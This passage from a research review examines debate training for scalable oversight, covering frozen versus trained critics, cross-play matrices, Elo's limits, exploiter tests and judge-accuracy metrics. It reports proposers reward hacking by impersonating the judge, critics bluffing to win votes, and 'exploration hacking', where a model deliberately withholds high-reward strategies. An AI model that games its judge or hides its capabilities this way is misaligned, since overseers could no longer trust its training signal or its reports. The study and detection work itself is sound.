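The small changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. A simpler judge prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points because it made the judge better at consultancy.

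In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, but two pairs did not benefit, so this advantage isn't enough. Those two pairs failed both conditions: their critics were no better than the unaided judge, and their judges checked less often once a critic was present. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the two conditions. Five pairs are also few for a general rule.

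Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced how often the judge approved wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The judge's rate of rejecting correct answers hardly changed. In training, reducing wrong approvals is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer teaches the proposer to give more like it.

In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's score after reading the critique came within 3 points of the critic's own score. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's ability to spot errors. This suggests a limit on what a frozen critic can do in a long training run, because its usefulness depends on how well it classifies the proposer's current answers, and training makes the errors it misses more common. Wu and colleagues saw such a decline when they froze the critic in their biography and programming runs. A critic that meets the condition at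 the start of training may therefore stop meeting it later. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did not test this, since it trained no models.

### Training the critic against a frozen proposer

If critics are useful mainly because they can classify answers, one could train them to do that directly. Kenton and colleagues tried this in the frozen-proposer experiment described earlier, which they ran to find out why the critic's reward had levelled off early in the main runs. With access to the correct answers, the critic learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to lead the judge to the right verdict.

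This critic had a harder job than the critic in ordinary debate, which only attacks solutions, because it also had to defend correct ones. Judges in these experiments also rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. A flawed argument can still reach the right answer, so a critic that finds a faulty step must also show that the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues think that persuading the judge of the truth in such cases is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

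The result is only partly encouraging for a trainer who wants to prepare a critic in advance and then freeze it. Problems with known answers could teach the critic to recognise errors before debate training starts. But the critic might still fail to convince the judge of those errors, and training it to win votes without access to the answers would also reward bluffing.

### Why the findings differ

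The two sets of experiments disagree about whether an untrained critic helps, as well as about the value of training one. Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimised critic was clearly better than none, and that optimising it had no detectable benefit. Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic was no better than none. An explanation has to account for why the untrained critic failed in Kenton and colleagues' experiments and why training it seemed to matter there.

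Best-of-10 and reinforcement learning differ most obviously in the strength of optimisation. Best-of-10 can make any given output at most ten times more likely, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare habit occur every time. Arcadia Alignment argue that their selection was still strong enough to be informative, since it raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points and in some cases produced judge hacking. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning trace similar curves of accuracy against reward, with reinforcement learning going further along them. They add that the correspondence is less clear with two players. Even if it holds, the frozen critic could fail at a point on the curve that best-of-N never reached.

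Exploits that work on many questions widen this gap. Nested best-of-N selects separately for each question, so an exploit that succeeds on one question is no more likely to appear on the next. If the untrained proposer impersonates the judge in one solution out of 1,000, a pool of 50 solutions has only about a 5% chance of containing an impersonation. In reinforcement learning, each success makes the exploit more likely on later questions. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, almost every solution eventually impersonated the judge.

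Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that such tricks generalize easily. When they trained on only a fifth of their problems, the gap between training and validation reward grew much more for the model rewarded using the true answers than for the one rewarded by the judge. They infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more readily than learning mathematics does, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes across questions. If so, a few questions on which the frozen critic and judge can both be fooled may be enough to spoil a training run. A critic that learns could also apply its countermeasures, and its own tricks for misleading the judge, to new questions. Best-of-N therefore probably understates both the benefits and the harms of training the critic.

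These differences could explain why a frozen critic fails late in training. They are a weaker explanation for why it would never help, if that is what Kenton and colleagues saw, because Arcadia Alignment's evidence suggests that a good prompted critic should help from the start. The quality of the critic is a likelier cause. Arcadia Alignment used a strong model and instructed it never to concede and to give specific failing cases. Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics may have been no better than the judge at spotting errors, or they may have endorsed wrong answers because their prompt allowed it.

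The type of judge may also contribute to the disagreement. Arcadia Alignment's judge gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first, which left a lot for a critic to add. Kenton and colleagues' judge worked through each solution at length and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so a critic had to be better to improve on it. However, Arcadia Alignment repeated the programming experiment with a judge that reasoned before answering. Without a critic, the proposer did better than it had with the earlier judge, but adding a critic still helped and optimising the critic still made no clear difference. The judge's reasoning therefore can't account for the whole disagreement.

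It is harder to say whether hidden reasoning increases or decreases the benefit of training. Kenton and colleagues' debaters could think privately for as long as they liked, so a critic can learn through training how to search for errors as well as how to describe them. But private reasoning should also make an untrained critic better, leaving less for training to add.

Finally, Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives each solution one critique and eight votes from the judge, while Arcadia Alignment average over 50 critiques. A single critique from a frozen critic has the same expected effect as that average, so over a long run it should push the proposer in the same direction. In a short preliminary run, though, the extra noise could hide a modest benefit. A trainer who freezes the critic could reduce the noise by sampling several critiques of each solution, but this would require more judge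 calls.

Both findings could be correct. A capable prompted critic probably gives most of the benefit while the proposer is lightly optimised, and training the critic becomes more worthwhile as the proposer learns to get past it. Testing this would require training the proposer twice, for the same number of updates and against the same model with the same prompt, once with the critic frozen and once with it learning. No debate-training run published by October 2026 appears to report accuracy for that comparison.

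In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum post about the experiments with five debater-judge pairs, one of the researchers says the team plans more training runs, using reinforcement learning on two versions of the game. One is the usual zero-sum debate. In the other, the debaters compete for reward only when they disagree. If they agree, they receive nothing, or a penalty if both are wrong. A critic in the second game would have no incentive to attack answers it believes are correct, which would remove one of the main reasons for a learning critic to bluff.

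## Tests that separate being right from beating one opponent

When both debaters are learning, the proposer's win rate in self-play doesn't measure progress. It stays flat if both sides improve at the same pace, if neither learns anything, or if they cycle through the same strategies. Against a frozen critic, a rising win rate shows that the proposer is learning, but it may be learning only to exploit that critic's weaknesses. To find out more, a trainer has to change the opponent or check the answers directly.

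### Matches between snapshots

In cross-play, the trainer saves snapshots of both debaters during a run and matches proposers with critics from other points in the run. The results form a matrix. In the two invented examples below, snapshots are numbered in training order and each entry is the proposer's win rate.

| Steady progress | Proposer 1 | Proposer 2 | Proposer 3 | Proposer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
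| Critic 1 | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Critic 2 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Critic 3 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Critic 4 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

| Cycling | Proposer 1 | Proposer 2 | Proposer 3 | Proposer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Critic 2 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Critic 3 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Critic 4 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

Each row has the same critic, so win rates that rise from left to right mean the proposer is improving. Each column has the same proposer, so win rates that fall from top to bottom mean the critic is improving. The diagonal shows the self-play win rate, where snapshots of the same age meet, and it is 50% in both tables. In the second table, each snapshot beats the opponent just before it, but the newest proposer loses to the oldest critic.

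The two tables differ only where the snapshots are at least two steps apart. The heat map in which Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling covers only neighbouring snapshots, so it leaves out the entries that would distinguish the tables. They matched each debater with opponents from the same point in training, from 5% of the run earlier, and from 5% later. Along the rows, the proposer's win rate rose until about 40% of the way through the run, and down the columns it fell for a shorter time.

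The early gains are consistent with either table. Proposal accuracy is better evidence that they were real progress, because it rose over the same period and levelled off at about the same point. The gains later faded, which counts against a loop like the one in the second table, where every snapshot keeps beating its predecessor. But a slow loop might change the win rates too little over 5% of the run to be distinguished from noise, and a fast one could return to its starting point between two snapshots.

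Playing distant snapshots against each other would help detect slow loops. For a run with a snapshot at every 5%, including the start, comparing neighbours takes 61 pairings and the full matrix takes 441. A few matches between early and late snapshots would be enough to distinguish the two invented tables.

Even a full matrix cannot reveal a weakness that the whole run shares. If no critic looked for a certain kind of error, every proposer could make it and still win. The matrix also measures only progress at winning the game, so proposers that got steadily better at fooling the judge would produce the first table too.

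### Why one rating is not enough

Researchers often reduce a matrix of results to one rating per player. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, every snapshot debated every other one twice per question, swapping sides the second time because some answers are easier to defend. Arnesen, Rein and Michael converted the results into Elo ratings, then used those to calculate each snapshot's chance of beating an average debater in the group. That chance rose from 31% for the starting model to 67% for the final one.

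Up to a choice of scale, Elo assumes that the log-odds of winning equal the difference between two ratings:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = rating of X − rating of Y

where p is the probability that X beats Y. The log-odds for X against Y and for Y against Z must then add up to the log-odds for X against Z. According to *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win probabilities only if the log-odds are consistent in this way. In a loop they are not. Every proposer in the cycling table averages 50%, so all four would get the same rating, and the loop would disappear from view.

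Elo can also fail without a loop. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. The order is clear, but Elo would predict from the first two results that A beats C only 57% of the time. The paper adds that Elo's predictions can quickly get worse when the group contains near-copies of one player. Snapshots from late in a training run, when the model is hardly changing, are likely to be near-copies.

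*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when results don't fit Elo's assumption, the long-run ratings also depend on how often each pair of players meets, which could mislead a debate trainer. Against the lopsided pool from earlier, a proposer that always gives answers with flaw A scores slightly higher than one that always answers correctly, so a rating based on equal numbers of matches would put the wrong proposer first.

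Some methods keep more of the information. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* describes a version of Elo that gives each player several extra numbers to represent loops, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proposes scores for how cyclic or transitive a game is. For the few dozen snapshots in a typical debate run, publishing the whole matrix is simpler.

### Opponents from outside the run

A critic that took no part in training may check for errors that no critic in the run looked for. It can come from a separate training run, another model, or the same model with a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues wrote two critic prompts. One told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and the other told it to point the judge to the part that most needed checking if it found no error. A trainer could use one prompt for training and the other for testing, but the test critic would have to be an untrained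 model, because in their runs training led to the same behaviour under both prompts.

If the proposer does worse against an outside critic than against its training critic, it may have overfitted to the training critic, but the outside critic may also just be stronger. Testing the proposer against both critics before and after training helps separate these explanations. Suppose training raises its win rate against the training critic from 50% to 85%. If its win rate against the outside critic rises from 40% to 70%, most of the improvement carries over. If it rises only to 45%, most of what the proposer learned works only on the training critic. If it falls below 40%, the proposer has probably learned habits that the outside critic can exploit.

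Lanctot and colleagues compared whole training runs in this way. Let D be the average reward when agents play with the partners they trained with, and O the average when they play with partners from other runs. Their measure of overfitting is

(D − O) / D

The losses of up to 72% in laser tag came from this measure. Every agent contributes to both averages, so differences in strength between runs largely cancel out. In debate, however, the measure can miss overfitting when both sides learn. The proposer may have learned to avoid its own critic's checks, while the critic may have learned to spot the errors its own proposer tends to make. Each then does worse against a new opponent, but because their rewards always sum to one, the two losses can cancel. The measure works better for runs that each used a different frozen critic, because only the proposers could adapt.

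The proposer trained against the judge as well as the opponent, so the trainer should run a separate test with a new judge. When Arnesen and colleagues did this, the debaters' win rates carried over to the new judge much better than the consultants' did.

An outside critic may still share the training critic's weaknesses. The ring trick that Wang and colleagues found against KataGo also occasionally beat two other Go programs built by separate teams. A strong opponent also may not be good at finding a particular player's weaknesses. A program that plays an equilibrium strategy, for example, limits its own losses but doesn't target its opponent's mistakes. When Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly optimal poker program against an easily exploited agent, the program won only 30% of what a best response would have won.

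### Training an exploiter against the finished debater

To search for weaknesses, a trainer can freeze the finished debater and train a new opponent against it. This differs from using league exploiters, because the debater does not learn from the result. If training produces the critic C, its score gives a lower bound on the exploitability of the frozen proposer A:

v − u(A, C) ≤ exploitability(A)

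The bound holds because C cannot be worse for the proposer than the worst-case critic. In a real debate, however, nobody knows v, the value of the game. Timbers and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the two players' exploitabilities together, which makes v cancel out. For a proposer A and a critic B, the sum is

the maximum of u(A′, B) over all A′ − the minimum of u(A, B′) over all B′

The trainer therefore needs two exploiters. If a new proposer earns 0.8 against the frozen critic and a new critic limits the frozen proposer to 0.5, the frozen pair's combined exploitability is at least 0.3.

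The better the exploiter learns, the closer the bound comes to the true value. In two small games where Timbers and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly, neural-network exploiters found between 86% and 97% of it. In chess, an exploiter beat an agent saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against those saved after 100,000 or more. Those later agents could still be beaten, since even with search the final one lost to the stronger settings of the chess program Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter failed because it never won at the start and so had nothing to learn from.

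A debate critic gets some signal even when it loses, because its reward is its share of the judge's votes. Starting the exploiter from the run's trained critic would also improve its chance of early wins, although it might inherit that critic's blind spots. Using several exploiters with different starting points would make a low result more convincing.

Buhl and colleagues proposed this test to catch exploration hacking, their term for a model deliberately avoiding high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them. But if the exploiter comes from the same model, it might hold back the same arguments, in which case the proposer would pass. They also suggest drawing many samples from a trusted model to estimate how much reward better exploration could earn.

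The amount of training an exploiter needs is also informative. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one losing line and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable in the worst case, but the first is much harder to learn to beat. A trainer should therefore report the exploiter's score at several points in its training.

### When the exploiter fools the judge

In Go, the exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained won because of how computers score the game. Before counting, human players remove stones that cannot survive, but most computer versions of the game don't. The exploiter steered its opponent into positions that the computer scored as a win for the exploiter but people would have scored as a loss. It had found a real error in the opponent's predictions, but that error is little evidence of how well the opponent plays Go under human scoring.

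An exploiter in debate can similarly win by misleading the judge. On problems with known answers, the trainer can detect this by looking at correct and wrong answers separately. In the invented example below, 80% of the frozen proposer's answers are correct.

| Critic | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training critic | 80% | 50% | 0.74 |
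| Exploiter that finds real errors | 80% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Exploiter that bluffs | 70% | 50% | 0.66 |

Both exploiters lower the proposer's reward by 0.08. The first shows that the proposer was winning with wrong answers because the training critic missed their errors. The second shows only that the judge believes baseless attacks. A trainer with labels could also reward the exploiter only for getting wrong answers rejected, which would remove its incentive to make baseless attacks on correct ones. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a frozen proposer suggests that an exploiter trained this way might learn slowly.

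Proposal accuracy is 80% in all three rows because the proposer answers before the critic says anything. The exploiter can only expose mistakes that the proposer makes anyway, so this test measures how much of the proposer's reward depended on a lenient opponent.

### Checking against correct answers

Proposal accuracy is the most direct test of whether a debater has learned to be right, since it involves neither an opponent nor a judge. But even on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues checked only the final answer, which a proposer can reach through faulty reasoning. Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the critic, so attributing a gain to the critic requires a comparison run without one.

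The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the training reward follows the truth. MCC can fall while accuracy rises, for example when the critic's bluffs hurt wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. Accuracy can also stop rising while the judge remains reliable, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' main debate runs, for reasons they don't know.

A third reason is arithmetical. Suppose the judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half the proposer's answers are correct, the MCC is 0.61. If 95% are correct, it falls to 0.39, even though the judge's acceptance rates haven't changed. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling MCC, so a proposer could appear to be reward hacking just because it became very accurate. This probably didn't distort their results much, because a rise in accuracy from 65% to 75% would lower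 the MCC in this example by only 0.02. Reporting the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers separately avoids the problem.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the MCC's rate of decline may be a better guide than its level to whether accuracy will last. In the runs where a rebuttal largely made up for a weakened judge, the MCC started lower than with the full-strength judge but declined at a similar rate.

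### Tasks without known answers

Debate is meant for tasks without known correct answers. For such tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training small debaters with a small judge and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for known answers. The trainer could first try this on mathematics, where the correct answers are known, to see whether the powerful judge's verdicts track true accuracy throughout a run. But the two judges may share some errors, and a proposer that learns to exploit those shared errors would appear to improve according to both. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble recognising persuasive but unsound arguments on subjective tasks.

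They also expect people to audit the results. Audits are good at finding common tricks. An auditor who read ten late solutions from the runs without a critic would almost certainly have noticed the proposer impersonating the judge. Detecting small differences in accuracy takes far more work. If auditors check 200 answers from each of two models that are right about 75% of the time, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, twice the gap that Kenton and colleagues found between debate and their baseline. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 3,750 answers from each model, and the auditors would have to judge them correctly.
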